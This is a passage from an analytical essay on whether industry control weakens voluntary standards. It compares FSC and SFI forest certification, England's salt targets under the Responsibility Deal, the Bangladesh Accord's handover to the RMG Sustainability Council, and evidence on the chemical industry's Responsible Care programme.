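Judge-Lord and colleagues studied a later period, 2008 to 2016, more systematically. They took a list of 48 social and environmental issues from a US Green Building Council report and checked whether each programme addressed each issue and whether it set mandatory requirements. Because the list came from an outside source, neither programme's priorities determined which issues were compared.

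The scope of the two programmes hardly changed. They already covered a similar range of issues, and both began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010. Both also became more prescriptive, but the FSC's American standard changed more, a pattern the study calls upward divergence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the industry programme starts with binding requirements on 20 issues and its rival with 25, and that eight years later the figures are 24 and 36. The industry programme has become stricter, with binding requirements on 4 more issues, but the gap has grown from 5 to 12. A timber company's claim that its programme has improved and a campaigner's claim that it has fallen further behind would both be true. Someone who looks mainly at the topics covered and the make-up of the boards may see little difference between the programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification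 Programs*, written for the US Congress, called the two very similar in many regards.

Judge-Lord and colleagues also compared the substance of some rules.

| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Old-growth forest | Map it as conservation forest, spare the oldest trees, restore some where it would naturally occur | Support and take part in conservation programmes |
| Threatened species | Survey for vulnerable species or assume that they are present | Protect threatened species at known sites |
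| Turning forest into other land uses | Forbidden, except on limited areas with clear and lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Worker safety | Post guidelines, put safety in contracts, keep records | Commit in writing to obey federal safety law, train workers on it |

The two programmes are most alike on worker safety, where the rules mostly require paperwork and training, and differ more where compliance means leaving valuable trees standing. The FSC's rule on threatened species requires a company either to look for rare plants and animals or to act as though it had found them. Under the SFI's rule, a company that has never looked may have few known sites to protect.

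The same difference appeared in the requirements each programme added over time. The FSC's were more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may even have benefited them. For instance, the current SFI standard requires companies to support forest research and fire prevention, which stops timber owners from free-riding on work that benefits them all. This rule may also help the forest, but it is weak evidence that the industry will accept a real sacrifice.

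The FSC's requirements may have increased less in practice than in the coded text. Dovetail, a research group that has compared the two programmes, points out that the FSC used nine regional standards in the United States until 2010. Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the new national standard with an earlier national template, which contained far fewer requirements, so some of the requirements that appear new may already have applied in particular regions.

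### How the SFI's rule on lost forest caught up

The gap between the SFI and the FSC can also narrow, as it did for rules on converting forest to farmland, housing or other uses. During the years that Judge-Lord and colleagues studied, the SFI had no specific policy on conversion, so it trailed the FSC on scope, prescriptiveness and performance level.

The SFI began with the conversion of one type of forest to another, as when a company replaces native hardwoods with pines. SFI (2014), a draft put out for comment, proposed limits on this practice. The current standard, SFI (2022), requires an ecological assessment before such a conversion and protects rare native forest types, although companies may also consider economics. It also excludes from certification land that a company has converted to a non-forest use. In March 2024 the board went further and explicitly barred the certification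 of land deforested after 31 December 2020.

The SFI thus went from having no rule to having a binding one with a cut-off date, which brings it much closer to the FSC on scope and prescriptiveness. The performance level is harder to judge, because the 2022 rule concerns which land a certificate may cover. Suppose a company owns 100,000 certified acres and clears 2,000 of them for housing. As the rule is worded, the company could remove those 2,000 acres from its certificate and keep the other 98,000 certified. It would have a much stronger reason not to clear the land if doing so meant losing the whole certificate.

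The programmes still argue about this in public. After *Wood Certifications* (Melton, 2024) compared them for BuildingGreen, the SFI objected to the judgement that it allowed more leeway for conversion. The editors stood by their analysis but welcomed the news of the March decision. The comparison can't have caused that decision, which came eight months earlier. Still, the SFI sent a rebuttal with eight numbered points within days, which suggests that it still cares how outsiders rank it.

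### The newest editions

Both programmes have rewritten their American rules since 2020. The SFI's 2022 edition added objectives on climate and fire. Companies must identify the risks that climate change poses to their forests, write a plan to adapt to them and report on their progress each year. In its 2024 letter the SFI said that no other forest certification required this, so the industry-backed programme seems to have moved first on climate. But the companies choose their own adaptation objectives, and the standard sets no minimum for their ambition.

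FSC US (2026), the FSC's American branch, published its new standard on 1 January 2026 after seven years of work. Auditors could use it from 1 April, and the 2010 standard expires on 30 September 2027. The new standard requires companies to consider the future effects of climate change and puts more emphasis on workers' rights, according to FSC US (2025). Its most demanding addition may be the requirement that at least 10 per cent of every certified forest be a conservation area, which comes to more than 3.61 million acres in total, as Tree Frog Creative's *Forest Stewardship Council US Announces Revised Forest Stewardship Standard Approved* reports.

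Some of the push for stricter wording came from the FSC's international organisation. Elbakidze, Dawson and colleagues explain in *Biodiversity conservation through forest certification* that it made its international rules more prescriptive in response to complaints that its national standards were inconsistent. The American revision brings the national standard into line with those rules, but it also makes some requirements easier for family forests to meet. This needn't count as weakening the standard, since an owner of forty acres does less damage than a paper company and has less money for paperwork.

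The FSC's American standard went almost sixteen years without a full replacement, whereas the SFI revises its standard on a five-year cycle. Companies under the SFI therefore get new rules more often, though the changes are usually smaller. Anyone who compared the programmes in 2024 had to choose between an FSC standard from 2010 and an unfinished draft. The SFI complained, with some justification, that BuildingGreen had used the draft.

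### Did industry backing weaken the rules?

The forestry record is evidence against the idea that standards simply erode under industry sponsorship. The SFI began as a short list of suggestions, and over more than twenty-five years it added mandatory measures, independent audits, board members from outside the industry and a rule against certifying deforested land. The industry association began tightening the rules while it was still in charge, and it gave up most of the board seats itself.

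The same history offers some support to people who distrust business control. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022), a dissertation that traced both programmes' standards to 2015, found that the SFI's rules changed as it moved from a purely industry-driven system to an independent organisation. The rules may have become stricter because the industry lost control of them, or the same campaigns and customers may have pushed the association into changing both the rules and the board. The timing fits either explanation, and both may be partly right.

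Kadam also found that the FSC and the SFI had both moved towards international criteria for sustainable forestry. This can be consistent with the widening gap that Judge-Lord and colleagues found, because Kadam compared general principles and criteria and left out the detailed national indicators. Two programmes can increasingly agree on what forest managers should consider even as their specific requirements diverge.

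Pressure on the SFI never stopped, either. In 2013, ForestEthics and Greenpeace filed a complaint against it with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency (Forest Policy Pub, *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission*, 2013). By then the SFI was an independent organisation with outsiders on its board, and it still had a stricter rival that buyers could choose instead. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how an industry programme behaves once campaigners and customers lose interest, which is when the pre-emption model predicts decline.

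Industry backing seems instead to have slowed the tightening and steered it towards cheaper requirements. Cheaper rules are not always worse for forests, because more landowners may accept them. A ban on logging near streams has no effect on land whose owner refuses to join. Jos Barlow, a conservation scientist, told the journalist Mehta that the FSC faced this dilemma, since few companies will sign up if its rules are too strict.

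### From rulebooks to forests

Coding a standard's text records whether a rule exists and how firmly it is worded, but can miss how much the rule restricts companies. The SFI, for example, sets a binding limit on clearcuts, where loggers remove nearly all the trees from an area at once. A company's clearcuts may average no more than 120 acres. But a company that makes nine clearcuts of 60 acres and one of 600 has an average of 114, and complies. The company must normally wait until the new trees are three years old or five feet tall before it clears adjoining land, so several clearcuts can join up over a decade or two. The standard also allows exceptions, for instance after natural disasters.

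The SFI requires companies to have a stream protection programme and to meet or exceed their state's recommended practices, but it sets no fixed width for the strip of trees that loggers must leave along the bank. This requirement looks weak as written, though strict state practices may make up for it. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S* found that the American programmes, as auditors applied them, had similar effects on streamside vegetation and the use of chemicals, even though their written rules on other matters differed.

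Overdevest and Zeitlin object to treating the strictest rules as the best ones. A wide buffer or a ban on clearcutting may suit one forest and do little for another, so they would judge rules by their results. They concede that most comparisons, including those that pushed the industry schemes to raise their standards, looked only at the written rules.

The evidence on results is mixed. *Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?* used official forest inventories to study small private owners, and found that certification had improved none of the three environmental outcomes measured. Kadam found that both the SFI and the FSC were associated with better outcomes under some conditions, measuring how well loggers in the state of Georgia followed recommended practices for the SFI, and the share of species under threat in different countries for the FSC.

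The FSC's enforcement also depends on auditors who are paid by the companies they inspect, although the FSC told Mehta that it had suspended more than 3,600 certificates since 2018. German scientists compared two logged sites in Russia, one of them FSC-certified, and found that companies had taken about 97 per cent of the timber from each. The FSC's director general said the findings had led it to look again at its Russian standard.

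## What happened when industry gained control: English salt targets and Bangladeshi garment factories

English salt targets and Bangladeshi factory inspections come closer than forestry to showing what happens when industry gains control. In forestry, the American timber association gave up most of its board seats while its rules were tightening. In the other two cases, firms gained more say over a voluntary programme that was already restraining them. Both programmes continued, so each can be compared before and after the change.

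### Salt targets with a threat behind them

People in rich countries get 75 to 80 per cent of their salt from processed food and ready meals, according to Magnusson and Reeve (2015) in *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*. Shoppers can't easily avoid it, since bread and muffins may contain a lot of salt without tasting salty. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), an independent British regulator, therefore set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010, mainly by getting manufacturers to change their recipes.

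The FSA consulted the food industry and in 2006 published salt targets for 85 types of food. The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory if too few companies met them. The FSA also kept its own databank of salt levels in processed foods and used national urine surveys to measure how much salt people ate. A public campaign and "traffic light" labels on packets were meant to make shoppers want less salt.

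Between 2004 and 2011, according to Magnusson and Reeve, the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent and in sweet biscuits by 25 per cent, but the country was not on course to meet the 6-gram target. In 2009 the FSA issued revised targets with a deadline of 2012, so delays had begun while the regulator was still in charge.

### The Responsibility Deal

A new coalition government took nutrition policy away from the FSA in 2010. The next year it moved the salt programme into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership of government, companies and health organisations. Companies signed pledges, wrote plans for carrying them out and reported their progress each year. They had to supply figures for some pledges but only a written account for others. The Deal kept the FSA's 2012 targets but left later targets to its industry partners. The Department of Health took over the monitoring.

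This gave industry partial control. Government and civil society also had representatives on the Deal's governing bodies, but industry had the largest group, Magnusson and Reeve report. Nothing happened to a company that refused to join or missed its targets. Companies also used this position to weaken a related pledge on calories, according to research by Panjwani and Caraher that Magnusson and Reeve cite. Industry got the numerical measures removed, and a promise to report on "progress" became a promise to report on "actions".

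On paper, the salt targets became stricter and broader under greater industry influence. In March 2014 the Deal's food network set more demanding targets for 76 categories of food, to be met by 2017, and added limits for popular takeaway and restaurant dishes. A company complied if 95 per cent of its products or sales met the 2017 targets and it had tried to cut the salt in the rest. About 60 per cent of manufacturers and retailers signed within a year, though Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's did not.

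### What the urine samples showed

Laverty and colleagues published the main test of the change in 2019, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* gathered other scientists' comments on it. The study used surveys from 2000/01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014, in which adults aged 19 to 64 collected their urine for 24 hours. This method is far more reliable than asking people what they ate, because most salt leaves the body in urine. In all but the earliest survey, participants also took tablets of a harmless marker. The researchers excluded anyone whose samples contained too little of it, since that meant the person had missed some urine.

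The study used an interrupted time series analysis, which fitted one straight line to salt intake up to 2010 and another from 2011, and compared their slopes.

| | Yearly fall before the Deal | Yearly fall under the Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g a day (0.12 to 0.29) | 0.11 g a day (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Women | 0.12 g a day (0.06 to 0.18) | 0.07 g a day (0.04 to 0.11) |

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is. Salt intake kept falling under the Deal, but at a little over half the earlier pace. The intervals overlap for both sexes, although the study found the change in slope statistically significant. By 2014 the average man was eating roughly 0.3 grams more salt a day than if the earlier trend had continued, a small difference for one person but potentially important across a whole population.

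### How the study got from salt to disease

Unlike the results so far, which rest on measurements, the study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Laverty and colleagues created an artificial population resembling England's and ran the simulation twice, once with salt intake falling at the old rate and once at the slower rate. In the model, extra salt raised blood pressure, which led to heart disease and stroke some years later. The model also linked salt directly to stomach cancer.

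The run with the slower trend had about 9,900 more cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 more cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018 than the other run. If the slower trend lasted until 2025, the model projected another 26,000 cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer. These figures are model estimates rather than counts of patients, and the estimates for deaths were even less certain. The model's estimate was about 710 extra deaths from heart disease and stroke by 2018, but the middle half of its results ranged from 510 fewer deaths to 2,300 more.

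Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the health effects looked extraordinarily large for such a small difference in salt. He doubted that salt contributes much to stomach cancer, which he attributed more to bacterial infection and other causes of inflammation. If he is right, the disease estimates are too high, but this would not change the measured slowdown, which is the only result that matters for judging whether business control weakened the programme.

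### Other explanations for the slowdown

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the Deal's effects from changes that would have happened after 2010 anyway. The ideal control group would be a similar country that kept its regulator in charge, but few countries run urine surveys often enough to serve as one. Alun Hughes of University College London thought it plausible that the old trend would have continued, but he told the Science Media Centre that this was impossible to verify.

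Australia offers a rough comparison. Its Food and Health Dialogue, a partnership with food companies that began in 2009, had fewer targets, no goal for the population's salt intake and no government monitoring of salt levels in food. Magnusson and Reeve cite a study that found salt fell by 9 per cent in Australian bread, 25 per cent in cereals and 8 per cent in processed meat between 2010 and 2013. Companies evidently make some cuts under loose supervision, as they did in England. But Australia never had a stricter scheme, so we can't use its results to measure how much England lost by weakening its own.

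The small number of surveys is a more serious weakness. Only two of the five took place under the Deal, one of them in its first year, so the later slope depends heavily on the 2014 survey. In each survey, between 43 and 61 per cent of the people invited took part. Laverty and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate yearly survey and got similar results, but that survey had between 6 and 42 people in each age and sex group.

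The earlier rate of decline is also uncertain. Magnusson and Reeve report that between 2001 and 2011 daily salt intake fell from 11 to 9.7 grams for men and from 8.1 to 7.7 grams for women. That is only 0.13 and 0.04 grams a year, which would leave little slowdown for men and none for women. Laverty and colleagues used figures that official statisticians had adjusted for changes in laboratory instruments, which may explain the difference. The adjusted series is probably better, and elsewhere in their article Magnusson and Reeve give 2011 levels close to those in it. Still, the size of the slowdown depends on that adjustment.

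Another possible explanation is that manufacturers had made the easy cuts first. On the earlier trend, men's salt intake would have fallen from 10.5 grams to about 8.5 by 2010, and women's from 8.0 to about 6.8. If each year had removed the same percentage of the remaining salt, rather than the same number of grams, intake would then have fallen by about 0.18 grams a year for men and 0.11 for women. The study found falls of 0.11 and 0.07, so gradually diminishing returns explain only a small part of the slowdown, although for women 0.11 is just inside the margin of error. When Laverty and colleagues reran their disease model on the assumption that the old decline would have flattened out, the extra cases of heart disease and stroke by 2018 fell from 9,900 to 6,100. A sudden end to the easy cuts around 2011 could explain more of the slowdown, but there is no obvious reason why cereal, bread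 and soup makers should all have reached their limits in the same year.

Sanders thought that salt reduction had stalled because many people dislike unsalted food. He declared past payments from food companies, including fees for meetings sponsored by Unilever, but taste surely does limit how far salt can be cut. England probably hadn't reached that limit, because people were still buying similar cheeses and processed meats with very different salt levels. Magnusson and Reeve also point out that people acquire a taste for salt by eating salty food, which is a reason to cut it in small steps. The industry partners would hardly have accepted tougher targets for 76 categories in 2014 if they had expected customers to reject less salty food.

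The slowdown therefore looks real, but it has more than one possible cause within the Deal. In 2011 the programme got new target-setters and a new monitor, and ministers no longer threatened a law. Under the pre-emption model, the loss of that threat would slow progress even if the FSA had stayed in charge. The salt record can't separate this effect from the effect of industry control. It also can't test the stricter targets of 2014, because the last survey was three years before they were due.

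### The Bangladesh Accord

Bangladesh shows in more detail what happens inside a programme when control shifts. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Within weeks global clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required brands to sign, but the Accord was a contract that the unions could enforce against those that did. According to Alke Boessiger, a union official quoted in Eastern Eye, two retailers had to pay large sums after unions took them to court. Walmart, Target and other North American retailers, wary of lawsuits at home, set up a parallel scheme without that risk.

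Unions and brands each had half the votes on the Accord's steering committee, and factory owners had none. Independent inspectors checked each factory and gave it one list of repairs, which spared owners from conflicting demands by different customers. Prentice and Wickramasingha (2025) explain in *Just transition in Bangladesh's readymade garment industry* that brands also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh, so that they couldn't avoid the cost of repairs by moving their orders elsewhere.

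When an owner refused to make repairs, the brands first notified the factory that it was breaking the rules, then sent a formal warning, and finally stopped buying from it. More than 200 brands took part, so the factory could lose most of its customers. Originally, the brands also stopped buying from every other factory in the same group.

Some factory owners who lost their customers went to court. By 2018 they had the support of the Bangladeshi government, which threatened to shut the programme down. In May 2019 the Accord's steering committee agreed with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the main owners' association, to hand over its work in the country. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC, took over in June 2020. Unions, brands and factory owners each hold a third of the votes on its board.

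The owners have only partial control because they can't pass a decision alone. But the unions no longer have half the votes, which had let them block decisions, so under a simple majority the brands and owners can outvote them together. The brands are also businesses, and a strict inspector can delay their orders.

The handover was otherwise unusually clean. According to the International Accord's notice on the transfer, *RSC*, the new council inherited all of the old office's operations, staff and infrastructure in Bangladesh. The brands stayed under contract. After the global unions gave notice in 2021 that they would leave the RSC, the brands agreed to a new binding deal that the RSC would carry out. The University of Essex has described the brands as no longer legally bound, but according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page, the current agreement is legally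 binding and covers 248 brands.

### Fewer factories lost their buyers

In February 2025 three labour groups, the Clean Clothes Campaign, the Worker Rights Consortium and the Maquila Solidarity Network, sent a highly critical memo, *Backsliding Toward Disaster?*, to the Accord's signatories. They argued that the owners' share of the votes was weakening the programme, and took most of their evidence from the RSC's published records and customs data.

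The three groups first objected to a change in the escalation procedure. A factory that has already received a formal warning can now get an extra grace period if it has shown "willingness/cooperativeness" or corrected 90 per cent of the faults in its initial repair plan. The groups reply that almost every factory has reached 90 per cent, including many that are still in trouble, and that the remaining 10 per cent may be the fire alarms. The change made the procedure less prescriptive, in the terms used for stringency, because inspectors must now judge an owner's attitude as well as the state of the building.

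The memo's counts fell sharply.

| Year | Factories moved to the warning stage | Factories moved to the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

The last row covers ten months, but at the same pace the full year would have brought only about 22 warnings and 6 terminations. The Clean Clothes Campaign and its partners attribute the decline to weaker governance. They also say terminations are far less common than under the Accord, but all their counts come from after the handover. The decline happened under a single system of control, so it can't by itself show the effect of changing that system.

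Safer factories would also need fewer warnings. After a decade of repairs, many of the worst buildings had presumably improved or closed. The table gives this explanation some support. The grace period helps factories that have already had a warning, so it can't directly explain why so few reached that stage. Terminations also didn't fall faster than warnings. There were 17 terminations for every 100 warnings in 2022, about 38 in 2023 and 28 in the first ten months of 2024. These ratios are rough, since a factory may get its warning in one year and lose its buyers in the next, but they don't suggest that the grace period was saving most of the factories that had been warned.

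Yet in a statement for the thirteenth anniversary of Rana Plaza, published with its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), the International Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories in the RSC's programme had still not fully dealt with the hazards inspectors had found. On average, factories had completed 81 per cent of their repairs by September 2026. That average is hard to interpret because it mixes factories that have been in the programme for years with new ones that have hardly started. But with hundreds of factories still to finish their repairs, a handful of terminations a year seems too few, unless the RSC had good reasons to be patient with nearly all of them.

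The most damaging evidence comes from the RSC's own minutes, quoted by the Clean Clothes Campaign. At a board meeting in March 2023, the RSC noted that "it is much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now". As background, the minutes recorded that warnings now came directly from the RSC instead of from the brands. Kamrul Islam is the marketing director of a knitwear company and has worked under both systems. He agreed in a conversation with the University of Essex that owners prefer the RSC's rules to the Accord's stricter ones, and neither he nor the RSC had an interest in making the RSC look lax.

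### Boilers that nobody inspected

The original Accord did not cover boilers. Campaigners pressed to add them after an explosion at the Multifabs factory in 2017, and in June 2019 the steering committee decided to start inspecting them that September. The RSC launched its boiler programme in December 2020. Four years later, it had not completed inspections at 1,211 of the programme's 1,476 factories. The RSC reported that a sixth of the boilers it had inspected by April 2024 had immediate safety problems.

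This is a slowdown, or at least a failure to keep the promised pace, even though the new requirement widened the standard's scope on paper. In January 2025 a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, a factory in the boiler programme, and injured at least 30 people. The RSC had never reported inspecting it.

The owners' seats can't have caused the whole delay, because it started before they had any. Rubana Huq, then president of the BGMEA, said in 2019 that boiler safety should be left to the industry and that "self-monitoring must begin". Factories refused to cooperate with the planned inspections. The Clean Clothes Campaign and its partners concede that brands on the steering committee preferred not to antagonise the BGMEA by pressing ahead. The programme stopped until the handover.

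A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. By September 2019 the factory owners already knew that the Accord would leave the following year, and could wait, so the last year of union and brand control was not a fair sample of how the old system worked. The pandemic then arrived just before the RSC took over. But neither fact explains why most inspections were still incomplete in December 2024. That year the RSC decided to hire 27 more engineers, after repeated requests from the labour groups and the union members of its board. This suggests that a shortage of inspectors was part of the problem, and that the board had taken a long time to pay for more.

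### Exports from factories that should have lost their licence

The memo's most solid evidence concerns a sanction that the owners' associations control. In the 2019 agreement, the Accord gave up its rule that brands who cut off one factory also had to cut off every other factory in the owner's group. In return, the BGMEA and its knitwear counterpart promised to withdraw a terminated factory's customs permit, which exporters need to import materials duty-free. If the associations didn't do so within four weeks, the brands were supposed to go back to cutting off the whole group.

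This could have been a tougher penalty than the old one, because a dangerous factory without the permit would struggle to survive by selling to brands outside the Accord. But the Clean Clothes Campaign and its partners found that the associations missed the four-week deadline for every factory terminated up to June 2023. Withdrawal took more than 13 months on average. The RSC never cut off a whole group.

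Shipping records show that at least 44 of the 57 factories terminated under the RSC by October 2024 were still exporting more than 60 days after termination, and 13 of them were still supplying brands that had signed the Accord. The three groups chose the 60-day cutoff to exclude goods already in transit. They put the value of exports from terminated factories at more than half a billion dollars.

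The safer-factories explanation doesn't work here because these factories had already failed, none had regained its good standing, and the deadline was fixed, so there is no need to guess how many violations existed. Business also had more control over this step than any other. Owners held a third of the board's votes, but their associations decided whether to withdraw the permits. Others contributed to the failure too. More than a dozen brands kept receiving goods from factories they had promised to drop, and the board, where brands and unions held two-thirds of the votes, did not enforce its own fallback. It is also possible, as the memo acknowledges, that losing a permit doesn't stop exports, although the industry said it would. In that case, the 2019 agreement had replaced a working penalty with an ineffective one before the RSC existed.

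The export records also complicate the case against the grace period. If a terminated factory can keep most of its trade, termination removes the inspectors without necessarily making the building safer, and giving a cooperative owner a few more months might protect workers better. That would be a reasonable argument for patience if the RSC could show that factories used the extra time to finish their repairs.

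### How far to trust the memo

The three organisations that wrote the memo are not neutral. All signed the Accord as witnesses, two have observers on its steering committee, and they want unions to hold at least half the seats on the body that replaces the RSC's current board. They also chose which records to present. Their complaint was not inevitable, however. In a 2021 statement published by Textile Focus, they welcomed the new agreement and said it kept the vital elements of the Accord, though it relied on the RSC to carry them out. They also describe the RSC's senior staff as competent and blame the board.

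Factory owners have a reasonable grievance about how the old system worked. Prentice and Wickramasingha note that the Accord excluded manufacturers and the Bangladeshi government from its main decisions, which weakened its support in the country, and that it left brands and owners arguing over who should pay for repairs. A safety programme run largely from abroad and backed by the threat of lost orders was always likely to meet resistance from a government that considered factory inspection its own job. Just Style reported that in 2021 the BGMEA answered the unions' warnings by saying the RSC and the government were more than capable of ensuring the highest standards of monitoring and inspection. The boiler and export figures make that hard to accept, though they don't show that buildings generally became less safe after 2020.

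Some evidence of pressure on the RSC comes from inside the organisation as well as from its critics. People at the RSC told the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi research institute, that employers and government agencies had put indirect pressure on it over workers' complaints. In a 2024 report, the RSC recorded "employer interference", including requests from association representatives that its staff not tell brands about allegations. These are reports of attempts, and the RSC's record of them shows that some of its staff resisted. Under the Accord, an inspector facing such pressure could point out that the owners had no say in the programme, but now they help to run it.

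### The dispute over wages and union rights

A later dispute concerned whether the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC) could take on new subjects. Workers could already complain about safety and health, and had done so more than 4,000 times by late 2025. The RSC counted sick pay and maternity pay as safety matters, but not wage levels or overtime pay. In October 2025 its board decided to accept complaints about wages, contracts, child labour, forced labour, discrimination and the right to join a union. The first phase was to cover 58 brands and 1,185 factories from 16 November, as Mirdha (2025) reported in *RMG Sustainability Council expands mandate beyond safety*. Abdul Haque, the RSC's managing director, promised to investigate any complaint a worker made, and the RSC argued in a document that a single system would be fairer and faster and avoid duplicated work.

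A week before the expansion began, the BGMEA told its members not to answer any letter from the RSC about the new complaints. The association said it was still reviewing the matter and wanted to settle its position after the next RSC board meeting (The Financial Express, 2025). Joris Oldenziel, executive director of the International Accord, defended the expansion and said his organisation remained committed to independence and impartiality (Singsit, 2025, *BGMEA concerned over Bangladesh RSC's labour rights expansion*).

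The RSC did not expand on time. A February 2026 update to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025) announced that the expansion was on hold and would follow a new phased plan approved by the RSC's board. The stated aims were to make sure everyone was ready and to prevent duplication. Those may be genuine reasons, since handling wage disputes at more than a thousand factories differs from checking fire doors. But the pause followed the BGMEA's instruction closely enough to suggest that it played a part.

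The episode also suggests that owners' influence doesn't depend only on board seats. The RSC's board adopted the wider remit while owners held a third of its votes. The owners' association then opposed it from outside by asking factories not to cooperate. Owners had used the same tactic against boiler inspections in 2019, when they had no votes. A board seat gives owners a quieter way to slow a programme down, but they can also slow it without one if enough factories refuse to take part and the brands don't insist.

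### Accidents and renewal in 2026

The factories still face outside pressure. By September 2026, a record 300 brands had signed the International Accord, the wider agreement that also covers Pakistan. The International Accord estimated that these brands bought about $26 billion of goods a year from the two countries. In July 2026, Bangladeshi government inspectors stopped production at three garment factories because of concerns about the buildings (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). However, the contract that binds the brands in Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

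Fatal accidents have continued. On 20 September a gas explosion and fire at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, near Dhaka, killed at least nine people. The International Accord reported the RSC engineers' preliminary view that a spark from an electric supply line near the edge of the site might have set off the explosion. On 3 December a boiler exploded at the Ali Fashion factory in Gazipur and burned twelve people, according to *12 sustain burns in boiler explosion at Gazipur garment factory* (2026).

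A few such accidents are not enough to show whether the RSC's inspections have become weaker, partly because some happen in factories that the programme doesn't reach. An earlier fire in the Mirpur district of Dhaka killed at least 16 people, and the Accord said that, as far as it knew, the RSC did not inspect the buildings involved. To judge the handover by its results, researchers would need yearly counts of deaths, injuries and workers in the RSC's factories, and the same figures for the years before 2020.

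Neither the salt study nor the Bangladeshi evidence has a control group, but Pakistan could provide one for Bangladesh. The Accord kept its older structure, in which only brands and unions vote, for its international work, and it now supports a programme in Pakistan that serves some of the same brands. Researchers could compare how long factories in each country take to repair a dangerous fault, and how often each programme acts when a factory misses a deadline. They would have to compare factories at the same stage of repair, because Pakistani factories only recently began their main repairs and will have more of the easy ones left.

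## Statistical comparisons of members and non-members of industry programmes

The salt and garment studies compare a programme with its own past, so they can't show what would have happened without the change. Other studies compare firms that joined an industry programme with similar firms that stayed out during the same years. Researchers have made this comparison most often for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's response to Bhopal. Most chemical firms never joined, and American law requires both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions.

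These comparisons can show whether a business-controlled programme makes its members behave more safely than they otherwise would. Responsible Care belonged to the industry from the start, so the comparisons can't show a programme weakening after an industry takeover.

### The selection problem

Firms choose whether to join a programme, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect safety. Researchers call this the selection problem. Suppose an industry has six dirty plants that each emit 100 tonnes a year and six clean ones that each emit 40. The owners of dirty plants need a better reputation more, so four dirty plants join a programme but only two clean ones do. The programme cuts emissions by 10 per cent at every plant that joins.

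| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty plants | 4 plants at 90 tonnes | 2 plants at 100 tonnes |
| Clean plants | 2 plants at 36 tonnes | 4 plants at 40 tonnes |
| Average of all plants | 72 tonnes | 60 tonnes |

Comparing members with non-members whose plants are similarly dirty shows correctly whether the programme is harmful. A comparison of overall averages makes it look harmful because members emit 20 per cent more than non-members.

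Comparing how much each group has improved would also help, but it can mislead too. Suppose the programme does nothing, while every dirty plant cuts its emissions by 20 per cent because it still has cheap improvements to make. The members' average then falls by about 17 per cent and the non-members' by 11, so the programme appears to work. The comparison can also make a programme look less effective than it is, if firms join because they find their pollution hard to cut and want good publicity instead.

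### Responsible Care and pollution

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) was the first large test of Responsible Care. It describes a programme with broad scope and almost no required level of performance. The chemical manufacturers' trade association, whose board consisted of industry executives, required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

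King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, so that a maker of industrial gases would not score well merely because its products are clean to make. As in the invented example, firms that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to join.

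Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the study's scale, or about 6 per cent of the typical spread between firms (one standard deviation). To deal with selection, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. The gap widened to 0.070, but its margin of error nearly tripled and it was no longer statistically significant. This estimate relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. The result therefore gives no reason to think the programme helped, but it can't establish that the programme did harm.

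From 1990 onwards, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than in the years before the programme began, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have done more to cut emissions at firms outside it, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to those firms. They also warned that members might simply have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

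Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That fits the claim that pressure improves conduct, but it suggests that the industry's own programme accounted for little of the fall.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for instrumental variables, which are influences that push a firm towards joining but don't otherwise affect the pollution being measured. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana enters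 the programme too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing the Louisiana plant with similar plants outside the programme is then closer to a fair test. For single-plant firms, the two economists relied partly on whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

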